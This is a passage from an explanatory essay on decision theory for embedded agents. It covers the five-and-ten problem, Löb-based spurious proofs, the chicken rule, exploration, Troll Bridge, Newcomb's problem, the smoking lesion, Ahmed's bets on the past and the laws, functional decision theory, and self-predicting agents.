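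In Slepnev's main example, the agent gets its proofs from another program. The agent checks each proof and, if it is valid and shows that some act is best, does that act. The other program searches for a proof that the worse of two acts is best, and by Löb's theorem it finds one. The agent accepts the proof and gets 5 instead of 10. An agent like this can't safely act on valid arguments from just any source, because someone who chooses which ones it sees can control what it does.

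### An agent outside its world

An agent with a Cartesian boundary doesn't have this problem. Its act is a free input to a function that it knows, so it works out that *f*(5) is 5 and *f*(10) is 10, and takes the $10. This calculation contains no statement about which bill the agent will take, so a proof of such a statement can't interfere with it. AIXI compares its acts in the same general way.

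The assumption of openness gives the agent a correct payoff for each of the two bills. The embedded agent goes wrong because it uses a true belief about what it will do to judge what it would get by doing something else.

It is hard to justify treating an agent's acts as open when no boundary separates it from the world. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the right answer seems obvious to people partly because they look at the problem from outside and have already separated the agent from the rest of the world. The agent can't make this separation from inside, because it can't observe how its payoff depends on its act.

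Benson-Tilsen notes that his agent could instead ask what the world would pay to any program that took the $10, and that this would give correct answers in the worlds he considers. He avoids this method because he wants to understand agents that can use logic to recognize copies of themselves. If a copy elsewhere in the world runs the same program, the agent can also infer from its own choice what the copy does, and an agent that imagines replacing only itself would miss this. Newcomb's problem, in which someone has already predicted the agent's choice, raises a similar difficulty.

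People seem to have no trouble taking the $10. Someone who knows she will take it can still see that the $5 would leave her with less. If she asks how she could come to take the $5, she may reach a strange conclusion, such as that she would have to be blind. This does no harm, because she is taking the $10 anyway. The agent in the five-and-ten problem has an equally strange belief about the $10, and that belief keeps it from taking the $10.

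A person could make the same mistake. A runner who is sure that she will stay in bed tomorrow might think that she would go running only if she were feverish, and conclude that running would be bad for her. If she stays in bed for that reason, she will never find out that she was wrong.

### Acting against one's own proofs

Vladimir Nesov proposed that the agent should do anything it can prove it won't do. Before comparing payoffs, it looks for a proof that it won't take the $5 and a proof that it won't take the $10. If it finds either, it immediately takes that bill. Researchers call this playing chicken with the universe, and Slepnev and Nesov used it in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*.

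The rule stops the argument for *S*. The agent can easily prove that if it takes the $10, it gets 10. If it could also prove *S*, it could prove that if it takes the $10, it gets 0. From these two results it could prove that it won't take the $10. The rule would then make it take the $10 at once and get 10, so *S* would be false. A proof of *S* would therefore no longer make *S* true, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

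This agent resembles the contrary voter, but it defies only proofs in its own logic, and if that logic is sound, it will never find one to defy. Benson-Tilsen showed that, for agents of the kind he studied, something like this rule is the only search strategy that guarantees the best payoff. The agent can get the same protection by trying the highest possible payoff first for every act, because a proof that it won't take a bill would then make that bill look as good as possible.

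He doesn't find the rule entirely satisfactory, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It isn't clear whether an agent that could edit its own program would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that use probabilities. They could take any act that they give a probability of 0, but in one framework this might raise the probability only to an infinitely small value.

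Another repair is to stop comparing acts. In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein considers an agent that acts only when it has proved that the act will achieve a fixed goal, such as getting at least $7. To take the $5, it would have to prove that taking the $5 gets it at least $7. That statement would be false if the agent acted on the proof, so an agent with sound logic can't take the $5. However, someone has to set the goal, and with a goal of $4 the agent might settle for the $5.

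Fallenstein adds that a more ambitious version brings the problem back. If the agent takes the $10 by default but switches to the $5 when it can prove that the $5 is better, it is comparing two acts again. It can then prove that taking the $10 would yield only 1 and take the $5, which makes the proven statement true.

### Adding doubt or random acts

An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs runs into a different form of the problem. To find the probability of a payoff given that it takes the $10, it has to divide by the probability that it takes the $10. If the agent is certain that it won't, the result is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined.

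No machine can be certain that its hardware will work, so an agent can remain slightly unsure what it will do. It can then divide by the probability of each act, but the answer may still be absurd. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that nearly always takes the left-hand path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly because a damaged agent would do many other foolish things. If the agent always goes left for this reason, it is making a mistake, because it has learned about the effects of cosmic rays and not about the right-hand path.

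A better method is to make the agent sometimes act at random, which researchers call exploration. If it picks a bill at random 2 per cent of the time, it will take each bill at least 1 per cent of the time and learn what each is worth. Once it has learned this, exploration costs it an average of 5 cents per choice. The agent must not be able to predict when it is about to explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about the others.

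Random exploration does more harm when some acts are irreversible, since the agent may shut itself off. What it learns from random acts can also be misleading. Demski and Garrabrant imagine such an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer could not predict a theft committed on a random impulse, so the agent may gain from it. But the interviewer would recognize an applicant who regularly stole and not hire them.

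A commenter on the online version suggested giving each act an infinitely small probability, so that the agent would never explore in practice. Garrabrant replied that this is still exploration, because the agent's doubt about what it will do is justified only if it really has a source of randomness. He thought such a source would in effect give the agent the counterfactuals it was supposed to work out, since the agent could consider what would happen if only its random part changed.

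Garrabrant also gave an example in which two agents with the same program each choose between the bills and get nothing if they choose differently. Even if each agent ignores proofs about its own act, it may be able to prove by Löb's theorem that the other takes the $5, and so take the $5 too. The commenter answered that both agents would contain the random element, so neither could prove what the other would do. This works as long as the two random elements are independent.

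One could also try to stop the agent from proving anything about its own act, but Garrabrant points out that it is hard to know what to forbid. An agent that can't prove "I take the $5" might still prove "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2", and use this to complete the argument.

### Troll Bridge

The researcher Sam Eisenstat found a case in which playing chicken leads to a new error. An agent wants to cross a bridge with a troll underneath. Crossing safely is worth 10, not crossing is worth 0, and being on the bridge when it explodes is worth −10. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for a bad reason.

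The agent's probabilities are consistent with logic, so it gives a probability of 1 to anything it can prove and 0 to anything it can disprove. It chooses the act with the higher expected utility, with one exception based on the chicken rule: if it gives crossing a probability of 0, it crosses. The troll regards this exception as a bad reason for crossing.

Let *C* be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The argument then has four steps:

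1. Suppose *C* is provable. The agent is then certain of *C*, so it gives crossing an expected utility of −10, which is worse than staying.
2. If the agent crosses anyway, it must be because it gave crossing a probability of 0.
3. In that case the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. So if *C* is provable, *C* is true.
4. The agent can prove all this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove *C*.

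The agent therefore stays put, certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed. Yet if it had crossed because it expected to cross safely, the troll would not have blown up the bridge. The agent would stay even if the explosion meant a loss of only a millionth of a unit and a safe crossing meant a gain of 10.

Exploration can fail in the same way if the troll also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses at random. An agent that learns from experience but also respects logic might cross safely for a long time, then discover the argument and stop crossing.

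One defence of the agent's reasoning is that if it would cross only when something had gone wrong with its logic, it may be sensible to expect the worst from crossing. But this seems to get things in the wrong order. A chess player has to work out what would happen after a move before she can know whether it would be mad to make it. If she starts by assuming that she would make the move only if she had gone mad, and would therefore play the rest of the game badly, she may reject a winning move.

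Another possible objection is that it's unfair to judge an agent by how well it copes with a troll who punishes its way of thinking. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* grants that a troll can fool an ordinary learning program by punishing exploration, but doesn't count this as the same problem. The learning program will cross if it starts out confident enough that the bridge is safe, while an agent that respects logic refuses however confident it was at the start.

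The post proposes that agents stop calculating the consequences of acts from conditional probabilities, but it doesn't yet offer a definite way to do this. The consequences and the conditional probabilities would agree in real situations but could differ in hypothetical ones, such as crossing the troll's bridge. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an earlier and more abstract version of the problem. This version counts against another repair, based on a conjecture of Garrabrant's that uses the length of proofs to identify an act's real consequences.

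### Is the problem an artefact of proofs?

Demski and Garrabrant think the five-and-ten problem matters because the agent knows everything about its world and the right answer is obvious, yet it is still unclear how an agent that reasons about itself as part of the world should reach it. One commenter on the online post saw the problem as another example of how brittle logic-based systems are, and said that engineers had almost entirely replaced them with statistical ones. This is a fair point about engineering, since a program that learned by trial and error would soon find out that $10 bills are worth more, but Demski and Garrabrant don't predict that future machines will pick up the wrong bill.

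Another commenter objected that the agent's program isn't defined to get the most money, so it doesn't fail at anything when it takes the $5. Demski replied that someone had once seriously proposed a program like it, and that a designer who had never heard of spurious proofs might write such a program by accident.

A stronger objection is that the whole problem comes from using the wrong "if". When people ask what would happen if they took the $10, they don't mean the "if" of formal logic, and almost any other "if" would avoid the spurious proof. The objection is right about the cause of the error, but someone still has to define a suitable "if" for an agent that knows its own program.

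The best-known proposal is to intervene on the agent's act while leaving its causes unchanged. This gives the correct payoff for each bill. But if the agent's program and the laws of physics lead it to take the $5, an intervention that makes it take the $10 describes something physically impossible. Suppose a demon would destroy the universe if anything broke the laws of physics. The demon should make no difference to the choice of bill, since nothing ever breaks those laws. Yet an agent that took the intervention literally would expect the universe to end if it took the $10.

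Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, FDT, and Artificial Agents* examines functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent considers what would happen if its decision algorithm gave a different output. An algorithm's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so asking this is like asking what would happen if 7 were even. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible condition a counterpossible. An agent using FDT evaluates counterpossibles by imaging, which moves the probability of each possible situation to the most similar one in which the condition holds. The agent then has to determine which impossible situation is most similar to the real one, and this seems as hard as the original question.

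Some formal work from 2025 deals with related questions. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) examines what a language model would have done in other circumstances. It argues that earlier methods, which modelled how the system picks each token (a word or part of a word), capture the wording of an act better than its meaning. This question is asked by an outside observer, so it doesn't involve the agent's proofs about itself. Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, considers how an agent can trust later agents that reason as it does. He suggests that it could prove that proofs of safety will exist in the future, without proving safety directly. The self-predicting agents of Meulemans and colleagues learn about their own policy from experience, so they don't have to prove anything about their own programs.

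Another objection is that an agent that knows what it will do has nothing left to compare. On this view, an agent that examined its own program would see that it takes the $10 and stop there. If it imagined taking the $5, it would be imagining a slightly different agent. Nesov replied by asking what the agent should do if it examines its program and concludes that it takes the $5. If it accepts this conclusion and stops, it will take the $5, and the conclusion will be correct. If it would reject any such conclusion and take the $10, a correct examination can't reach that conclusion. What the agent can correctly learn about its act therefore depends on how it would respond to learning it, so it still needs some way to tell that the $10 is better.

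## When does treating a choice as uncaused give bad advice?

An agent that treats its own act as an intervention can see that taking a $10 bill pays more than taking a $5 bill. This works because nothing else in the problem depends on how the agent chooses. In other problems, whatever makes an agent choose as it does also affects how much money is in a box or what another agent will do, and an agent that ignores this connection can end up with much less money.

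### Observing an act and setting it

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the standard theory of the difference between observing something and setting it. Suppose, as before, that the runner has a 0.1 chance of being short of iron if she runs and a 0.4 chance if she stays in bed, because a shortage makes people reluctant to exercise. Her friend thinks there is a 0.3 chance that she will run, and so a 0.31 chance that she has a shortage. If the friend then sees her running, the chance falls to 0.1. But if the friend drags her out of bed and makes her run, the chance stays at 0.31, because her run now has nothing to do with her blood. Pearl writes the two probabilities as

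$$P(\text{shortage} \mid \text{run}) = 0.1, \qquad P(\text{shortage} \mid do(\text{run})) = 0.31$$

In his models, arrows lead from each cause to its effects. An intervention on a variable removes the arrows leading into it and keeps those leading out. The forced run can still strain her knee, but it is no longer evidence of anything that came before it.

Two theories of choice differ over which of these probabilities to use. In evidential decision theory, the value of an act *a* is

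$$V(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\, u(a, s)$$

where *s* runs over the possible states of the world and *u*(*a*, *s*) is how good it would be to do *a* in state *s*. The best act is the one a person would be most pleased to learn that she had done. Richard Jeffrey's theory is of this kind. Causal decision theory, in Pearl's notation, uses the other probability:

$$U(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid do(a))\, u(a, s)$$

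Its founders wrote before Pearl and mostly used counterfactuals instead, which makes a difference in some of the stranger cases.

If running doesn't affect the runner's iron level, the causal calculation assigns the same probability to a shortage whether she runs or not. That would be right if her choice were independent of her iron level, but someone can calculate this way without believing that it is. To find out whether doing so is a mistake, we need to look at cases where people who ignore a sign end up worse off, and ask whether they chose badly or were only unlucky.

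### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the best-known case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A player sees a clear box that holds $1,000 and a closed box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only the closed one. Yesterday a predictor studied her and put the million in the closed box only if he expected her to take that box alone. He is right about 99 per cent of the players who take one box and 99 per cent of those who take both, and she knows all this.

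If she conditions on her act, the expected winnings are

$$\text{closed box only: } 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000$$

$$\text{both boxes: } 0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

If she treats her act as an intervention, she uses a single credence *q* that the million is there, because nothing she does today can affect what the predictor did yesterday:

$$\text{closed box only: } 1{,}000{,}000q, \qquad \text{both boxes: } 1{,}000{,}000q + 1{,}000$$

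Taking both boxes is then better by $1,000 whatever *q* is. The two calculations disagree whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 per cent, because conditioning favours taking only the closed box above that threshold.

People who would take one box argue that a player who wants money should do the same, because she knows that players who take only the closed box usually leave with more. About 99% of them leave with a million dollars, while about 99% of players who take both boxes leave with $1,000.

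People who would take both boxes reply that this comparison is unfair. The rich players had a million dollars in front of them before they chose, and each passed up another $1,000. The poor players had only $1,000 in front of them and took it. Suppose a friend who wants the player to be as rich as possible can see into the closed box. He will hope that she takes both boxes, whether he sees a million dollars or nothing. She already knows what this better-informed friend would tell her, so it seems perverse to ignore it. A one-boxer can answer that when a player takes this advice, her friend is nearly always looking at an empty box.

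No experiment could settle the matter, because both sides expect the same results. They also agree about what to do in some similar cases. If the player could have taken a pill last week that would make her leave the clear box behind, a causal decision theorist would have told her to take it, since the pill would have affected the prediction. They can also agree when the choice causes the prediction. Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* describes a seer whose prophecies are generally caused by the events they are about. If such a seer filled the boxes, choosing only the closed box would help put the million in it, so a causal decision theorist could make that choice.

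So the dispute is only about what to do after the prediction, when the player can no longer affect it. Her options are open in the sense used here, because she will get whichever boxes she reaches for. But her choice is not independent of the prediction, because the predictor took an outside view of her decision, and what she chooses is evidence of what he predicted.

### Playing against a copy

A reliable predictor of people may never exist, but running the same computer program twice is easy. Meulemans and colleagues describe a program playing one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The program has the information that its opponent is a copy, and its only goal is a high score for itself.

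If an agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself treats its move as an intervention, it holds the copy's move fixed, so defecting earns one more point whatever the copy does. If it instead conditions on its move, it expects the copy to do the same thing, so cooperating earns 2 points and defecting earns 1. David Lewis argued in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem, with the other player's cooperation in place of the million dollars.

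It is harder here to say that the cooperating programs were just luckier. A pair of cooperating programs and a pair of defecting ones start with the same options, and the cooperating pair does better only because of how its members choose. A causal decision theorist can still reply that neither program can change what the other does. The essay *Can you control the past?* disputes this for deterministic software twins that receive exactly the same inputs. If one twin writes a word on a whiteboard, the other writes it too, even light years away. The essay concludes that each can "control" what the other writes without any causal contact, though it grants that this is extremely weird. One can avoid the word "control" and still think that a program should take the connection into account when choosing.

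Most pairs of similar agents are not exact copies. Let *x* be the probability that the other player cooperates given that one cooperates oneself, and *y* the probability that it cooperates given that one defects. Then

$$V(\text{cooperate}) = 2x, \qquad V(\text{defect}) = 3y + (1 - y) = 1 + 2y$$

Cooperating is better only if *x* − *y* is more than ½. For exact copies, the difference is 1. For two strangers who have read the same book on game theory, it might be 0.1, in which case conditioning on the act also favours defecting. A slight resemblance between two people is therefore not a good reason to expect cooperation.

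### The smoking lesion

If evidential decision theory always did better, the lesson would be simple, but in another well-known case it seems to give bad advice. In this imaginary world smoking is harmless. Smokers get cancer more often than other people because a lesion causes both cancer and a craving to smoke. (The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested in the 1950s that a shared genetic cause might explain the real correlation, and he was wrong.)

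Suppose half the population has the lesion and therefore the craving. Of the people who have it, 90 per cent smoke and 20 per cent get cancer, whether or not they smoke. Of the people who don't have it, 10 per cent smoke and none get cancer. The risk of cancer is then 18 per cent among smokers and 2 per cent among non-smokers. If smoking is worth 5 and cancer costs 100, conditioning on the act gives

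$$V(\text{smoke}) = 5 - 18 = -13, \qquad V(\text{abstain}) = -2$$

An intervention leaves the risk at the population average of 10 per cent:

$$U(\text{smoke}) = 5 - 10 = -5, \qquad U(\text{abstain}) = -10$$

Nearly everyone who considers the case thinks she should smoke if she enjoys it. Abstaining wouldn't protect her, and would be like refusing to see a doctor because people who see doctors are more often ill. Her choice isn't independent of the lesion, since smoking would be a sign of it, but she does better by reasoning as if it were.

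The usual defence of evidential decision theory, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed in the 1980s, starts from the fact that she can notice her own craving. It is called the tickle defence because a craving is a sort of tickle. Once she notices the craving, her risk is 20 per cent whether or not she smokes, so smoking is worth −15 and abstaining −20. If she notices no craving, her risk is zero and smoking is worth 5. Either way, conditioning on everything she knows leads her to smoke. The advice was misleading because she took too crude an outside view, treating herself as a random member of the population and ignoring what she knew about whether she had a craving.

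The defence works only if the lesion acts through something she can notice. If it biased her reasoning without her being aware of it, her decision could still give her new evidence about whether she has the lesion. But then she would have another reason to doubt the figures. They describe people who mostly smoked because they felt like it, while she is deciding by a calculation about lesions, so the 18 per cent may not apply to her.

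Eells thought that the same defence would lead an evidential decision theorist to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. This is plausible if, for example, the predictor relied on a questionnaire about greed and the player remembers her answers. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about what is in the closed box, so she should take both boxes on either theory. It is less plausible if the predictor worked through her whole train of thought in advance. His forecast then depends on the conclusion she reaches, and she can't learn that conclusion from any feeling she has before she reaches it. A program playing against its copy is in the same position.

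Treating a choice as uncaused does little harm in everyday life because a person already knows, or could find out by paying attention, most of what her choice would reveal about her health or character. The two theories give different advice only when she would learn something new from the choice itself, and then mainly because someone or something else has gone through the same reasoning.

### A bet on the past

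Newcomb's predictor makes mistakes, so a player who takes both boxes can at least hope for $1,001,000. The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised a case, Betting on the Past, that rules out even this hope. In an early version, *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie has to choose between two bets on a proposition *P*:

| | *P* is true | *P* is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

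*P* is the proposition that yesterday the world was already in a state that would cause her to take Bet 2. Suzie believes in soft determinism, which means she thinks that earlier causes determine which bet she takes and that she is nevertheless free to take either. Since she can't affect yesterday, she uses the same credence *p* in *P* for both bets:

$$U(\text{Bet 1}) = 10p - (1 - p) = 11p - 1$$

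$$U(\text{Bet 2}) = p - 10(1 - p) = 11p - 10$$

Bet 1 is better by $9 whatever *p* is. But if she takes Bet 1, the state of the world yesterday caused her to take it, so *P* is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, *P* is true and she wins $1. She can work this out before she chooses. The argument for Bet 1 depends on the $10 win and the $10 loss in the table, but neither can happen. Ahmed concludes in *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past* that this refutes causal decision theory, because it favours a bet she is certain to lose over one she is certain to win.

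Ahmed thinks Suzie is choosing between two roads that were separate all along, one with a past that leads to Bet 1 and the other with a past that leads to Bet 2. He thinks it is misleading to picture a decision as a fork in a single road.

The example is compatible with openness, since Suzie's choice will cause her to take whichever bet she chooses. Joyce holds that a person can't see herself as entirely free to do something unless she believes that her decision would cause her to do it, and Suzie can believe this about either bet as firmly as anyone could. If she goes wrong, it is by treating her choice as if it were no evidence about the past.

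Wolfgang Schwarz, in the blog post *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, argues that the case against Bet 1 is weaker than it looks. No bookmaker could examine the whole state of the world as it was yesterday, so the bookmaker would presumably wait to see which bet Suzie took and infer from that whether *P* was true. Her payoff would then depend on what she does today, so a causal decision theorist, too, would take Bet 2.

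Suzie may also be able to affect *P*. On a natural reading, *P* means little more than that she will take Bet 2 and that this won't happen by chance. She can make that false by taking Bet 1. To make the prize depend on something she can't affect, Ahmed has to replace *P* with a description of the distant past that doesn't mention what the past will cause.

With these changes, Schwarz thinks the case is much like Newcomb's problem. The ancient state of the world is in effect a prediction that she will take Bet 2. It would be good news if that prediction had been made, but she can't affect it now. Schwarz has no strong intuition about what she should do, but he leans towards the equivalent of Bet 1. This is at least consistent with taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but it is harder to accept here because the predictor in Ahmed's case never makes a mistake.

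Schwarz gives a useful warning about wording. Suppose someone can bet that everything is just as it actually is, winning $1 if she is right and losing $10 if she is wrong. She can instead bet against this proposition, winning $10 if she is right and losing $1 if she is wrong. The proposition can't be false, so she should bet on it. But if she expects to do so and asks what would happen if she bet against it, it seems that she would win, because her bet would then be different from what it actually is. The sentence changes meaning partway through this argument, and the same can easily happen in arguments about "the actual laws" or "the actual past".

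### Holding the laws fixed as well

In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed follows Betting on the Past with a companion case, Betting on the Laws, which Schwarz takes more seriously. Suppose a woman has strong evidence for a deterministic theory of physics and cares only about telling the truth. Someone asks her whether the theory is true, and she must say yes or no. Obviously she should say yes.

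Let *D* be the claim that the theory, together with the state of the world 10,000 years ago, entails that she will say no. She can't affect whether *D* is true. Suppose *D* is true. If she says yes, the theory has made a false prediction, so her answer is false. If she says no, there is still a small chance that the theory is false and her answer true. Now suppose *D* is false, so the theory entails that she will say yes. If she says no, the theory is false and her answer is true. If she says yes, there is a small chance that she is wrong. She does better to say no in either case, so causal decision theory seems to require her to deny a theory that she has every reason to believe.

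In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz traces both of Ahmed's cases to the same problem. A causal decision theorist compares her options while holding fixed whatever she can't affect, including the distant past and the laws of nature. But if the laws are deterministic, they and the past together entail what she will do, so she can't hold both fixed and still consider doing something else.

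McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* explains that philosophers who define causal decision theory with counterfactuals therefore have to say which would have been different if an agent had chosen otherwise, the past or whether the laws held. Suppose Suzie in fact takes Bet 2. If the past stays as it was, she would have won $10 by taking Bet 1, at least when *P* is a plain description of the past. If the past changes instead, she would have lost $1.

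Cian Dorr prefers to let the past change. Schwarz explains that this leads to taking Bet 2 and affirming the theory, which are also Ahmed's answers. Ahmed objects that a decision theory that does this hardly deserves to be called causal, since nobody thinks that Suzie's choice causes the past. Schwarz similarly worries that if Suzie takes Bet 2, the past will be favourable, but not because she took it, and it isn't clear why she deserves any credit for the choice.

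Timothy Luke Williamson and Alexander Sandgren, in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, blame the bad advice on the standard method of assessing counterfactuals, which implies that a deterministic law would have been false if anyone had acted otherwise. They offer two repairs. One is to allow impossible worlds, in which the laws hold and the person still acts differently. The other is to describe the bets with names that pick out the same laws in every imagined situation, so that the bets are always about the same laws. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, also wants to say that if a person had chosen differently, nothing would have broken the laws and the distant past would have been the same. Both claims sound right, but standard theories have to deny one of them, and Gallow thinks that denying either causes problems for causal decision theory.

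The combinations that cause the trouble are impossible. In the table of Suzie's bets, she wins the $10 prize only if the past causes her to take Bet 2 and she takes Bet 1. Solomon argues in *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem* that nobody can sensibly say how good such a combination would be. But the reasoning that leads people to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem also gives these combinations a probability above zero, so the expected utility of the act is undefined. On this view, causal decision theory favours neither bet, rather than favouring the wrong one.

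Some defenders are happy with that result. Joyce suggested in a 2016 review of Ahmed's book that cases like these may not be real decision problems, although Schwarz reports that Joyce ended up defending the view that the woman should deny the theory. Schwarz is tempted to say that there is no fact about what to do in either case. This is hard to believe about Betting on the Laws, because a woman who wants to tell the truth and has excellent evidence for a theory does not face a deep puzzle when asked whether it is true.

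In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Adam Elga gives a reason to doubt that any repair will work completely. He asks whether such a woman has to affirm the theory, and whether a player has to take both boxes when doing so is better whatever the facts the choice doesn't affect. People drawn to causal decision theory want to answer yes to both. Ahmed had shown that many existing decision theories don't allow this, and Elga extends the challenge by tying the payoffs of a Newcomb problem to the truth of the laws. Anyone who accepts his argument has to give up one of the two answers, at least for problems of that kind.

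In *Decision, causality, and predetermination* (2023), Boris Kment tries to keep the popular verdict in both Newcomb's problem and Ahmed's cases by combining the two decision theories. The weight he gives each theory depends on how strongly a person believes that facts she can't affect determine her act. This fits the difference between Suzie, who is sure that the past determines her bet, and an ordinary player, who thinks only that the predictor is reliable. Oddly, though, a player who became convinced of determinism might have to switch from taking both boxes to taking only one, although she had learned nothing new about the predictor.

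These cases matter more for theories of counterfactuals than for most decisions. Hardly anyone cares about the exact physical state of the world 10,000 years ago, so the runner can hold it fixed or let it vary and still reach the same conclusion about tomorrow morning. But the cases show that a person who believes in determinism and treats her choice as an intervention can end up counting on outcomes she knows to be impossible.

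### Choosing the output of a function

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose a third theory, which recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion case. An agent using it asks which output of its decision function would have the best results, given that everything in the world that computes the function would produce the same output.

Newcomb's predictor must have worked through something like the player's reasoning to predict her so well. If her decision function outputs "closed box only", his model of her does too, so she will probably find the million. The same reasoning leads two copies of a program to cooperate. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion doesn't compute anything and would be there whatever her function's output was, so she may as well smoke. She can work this out without noticing a craving.

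Yudkowsky and Soares claim that functional decision theory also does better than causal and evidential decision theory in Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem. A man is stranded in the desert with no money on him. A driver will take him to town only if she thinks he will pay her $1,000 when they arrive, and she is very good at reading faces. Once he is in town, paying has no good effects, so he should keep the money according to causal decision theory. Evidential decision theory gives the same answer, because he already knows that she rescued him and paying wouldn't be further evidence of it. The driver can tell that a follower of either theory won't pay, so she leaves him in the desert. A follower of functional decision theory pays, because the driver's forecast and his choice both depend on the output of the same function, so she gives him a lift.

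The theory is harder to apply when a predictor uses a cruder method. If he went by the player's shoe size, she should take both boxes, since her shoes don't compute her decision. But if he is a psychologist using rules of thumb based on thousands of earlier players, his rules may imitate her reasoning in only some respects, and someone has to decide whether that is enough to count as computing her decision. The theory also relies on counterpossibles, and there is no generally accepted way to evaluate them.

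Yudkowsky and Soares judge a theory by how much its followers end up with. This won't persuade everyone either, because someone who takes both boxes has already rejected it as a test of whether a player chose well. The test is most convincing when a person is choosing what sort of agent to be or to build. Even on causal decision theory, someone writing a program that will face Newcomb's predictor has good reason to make it take one box, if she writes it before the prediction is made.

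### Agents that predict their own acts

Meulemans and colleagues want to explain cooperation between similar agents without imagining that a function gives a different output. In their account, each universe an agent considers possible includes the agent's own policy, so learning about its own actions can change its beliefs about everything else. When the agent considers cooperating, it gives more weight to universes in which it cooperates and uses the new weights to predict what will happen. This is a form of evidential decision theory. An agent that treated its acts as interventions would revise its weights only in response to observations, not to its own actions.

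The agent acts as though its choice decided which universe it had been in from the start, much as Suzie chooses between roads in Ahmed's picture. Meulemans and colleagues think an embedded agent should reason this way, since its choice is part of how the system it is modelling develops. They think causal decision theory suits an agent that is separate from that system. A causal decision theorist can accept this description and still take both boxes, because she imagines her choice as coming from outside the universe only to isolate its effects.

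The framework does give independence an exact meaning. Let *w*(π, ν) be the prior probability of a universe in which the agent has the policy π and the rest of the world behaves according to ν. The strength of the connection between the two is

$$S = \log \frac{w(\pi, \nu)}{w(\pi)\, w(\nu)}$$

If *S* is zero for every universe, the agent's policy carries no information about the rest of the world. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an agent behaves exactly like one that treats itself as separate from its environment. They also prove that removing the connections between its policy and the rest of the world from an agent's beliefs never improves its predictions, averaged over the universes it thinks possible.

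They argue that an agent who prefers simple hypotheses will not start by assuming that its policy is independent of the rest of the world. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe an agent. Describing two unrelated agents then takes about 2,000 bits, while describing two copies takes little more than 1,000, so a prior like AIXI's enormously favours copies. They prove that every prior of this kind links the agent's policy to the rest of the world, whichever universal computer is used to measure length. For some pairs of policy and world, there is no limit to how strong the link can be. Whether the agent should expect a particular opponent to be similar still depends on what it has seen that opponent do.

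An example shows how this can lead to cooperation. Two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma over and over, with the same payoffs as before, and each cares only about the current round. Each starts with a credence α that the other has the same policy as itself. Otherwise it takes the other's policy to be an independent draw from the same range. They break ties in the same way, so they always make the same move, but they don't know this in advance. Let *m* be the prior probability that a policy drawn from this range would have defected in every round so far, given that the opponent did. If both have always defected, each agent's credence that the other is a copy is now

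$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1 - \alpha)m}$$

This credence is also how much the agent's own cooperation would raise the probability that the other cooperates, so the agent cooperates once this credence exceeds ½. If α is 0.2, and *m* is 0.5 after one round, 0.3 after two and 0.2 after three, the credence rises from 0.2 to 0.33, then to 0.45 and 0.56, so the agents defect three times and cooperate from then on. If α is 0.05 and *m* never falls below 0.1, the credence never gets above about 0.34, and they defect forever.

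The general theorem covers repeated games in which every agent can see every move. It assumes that each agent gives some probability to the true universe, including the agent's own part in it, and always gives every act a nonzero probability. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents get arbitrarily close to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs and those beliefs accurately predict what it will observe. Copies of an agent can be in such an equilibrium whether they cooperate forever or defect forever.

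The agents can still be wrong about moves they don't make. Suppose one of the agents in the example plays against a simple machine that defects three times and then cooperates whatever the agent does. The agent sees the same moves it would see if it were playing a copy, so it keeps cooperating and gets 2 each round. It could get 3 by defecting, but it expects that if it defected, the other player would be defecting too, and it never tests this. A causal decision theorist would do better against the machine and worse against the copy.

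The framework doesn't avoid the smoking lesion problem either. An agent that conditions on its acts will abstain from smoking if it knows only that smokers have more cancer. Like any other evidential reasoner, it has to observe its craving, or something else that carries the same information, before it can see that smoking would do no harm.

The most general agents in the framework are also impossible to build. They must all share something like a reflective oracle to avoid an endless regress of predicting each other's predictions. Meulemans and colleagues accept that real systems would probably give no weight to the true universe, and they leave open how much of the theory would then hold. They think the theory may still matter in practice, because many AI agents share an underlying model and so have good reason to expect similar behaviour from each other.

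They also show that conditioning on one's own acts can trap an agent in a false belief. An agent may believe that departing from its usual policy would be a sign that it lives in a bad universe. It then never departs, so it never finds out that the belief is false. For any deterministic policy and environment, some beliefs would trap an agent in this way. The runner who stays in bed because she thinks she would go running only if she were feverish is in the same trap.

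## How accurately do people predict their own behaviour?

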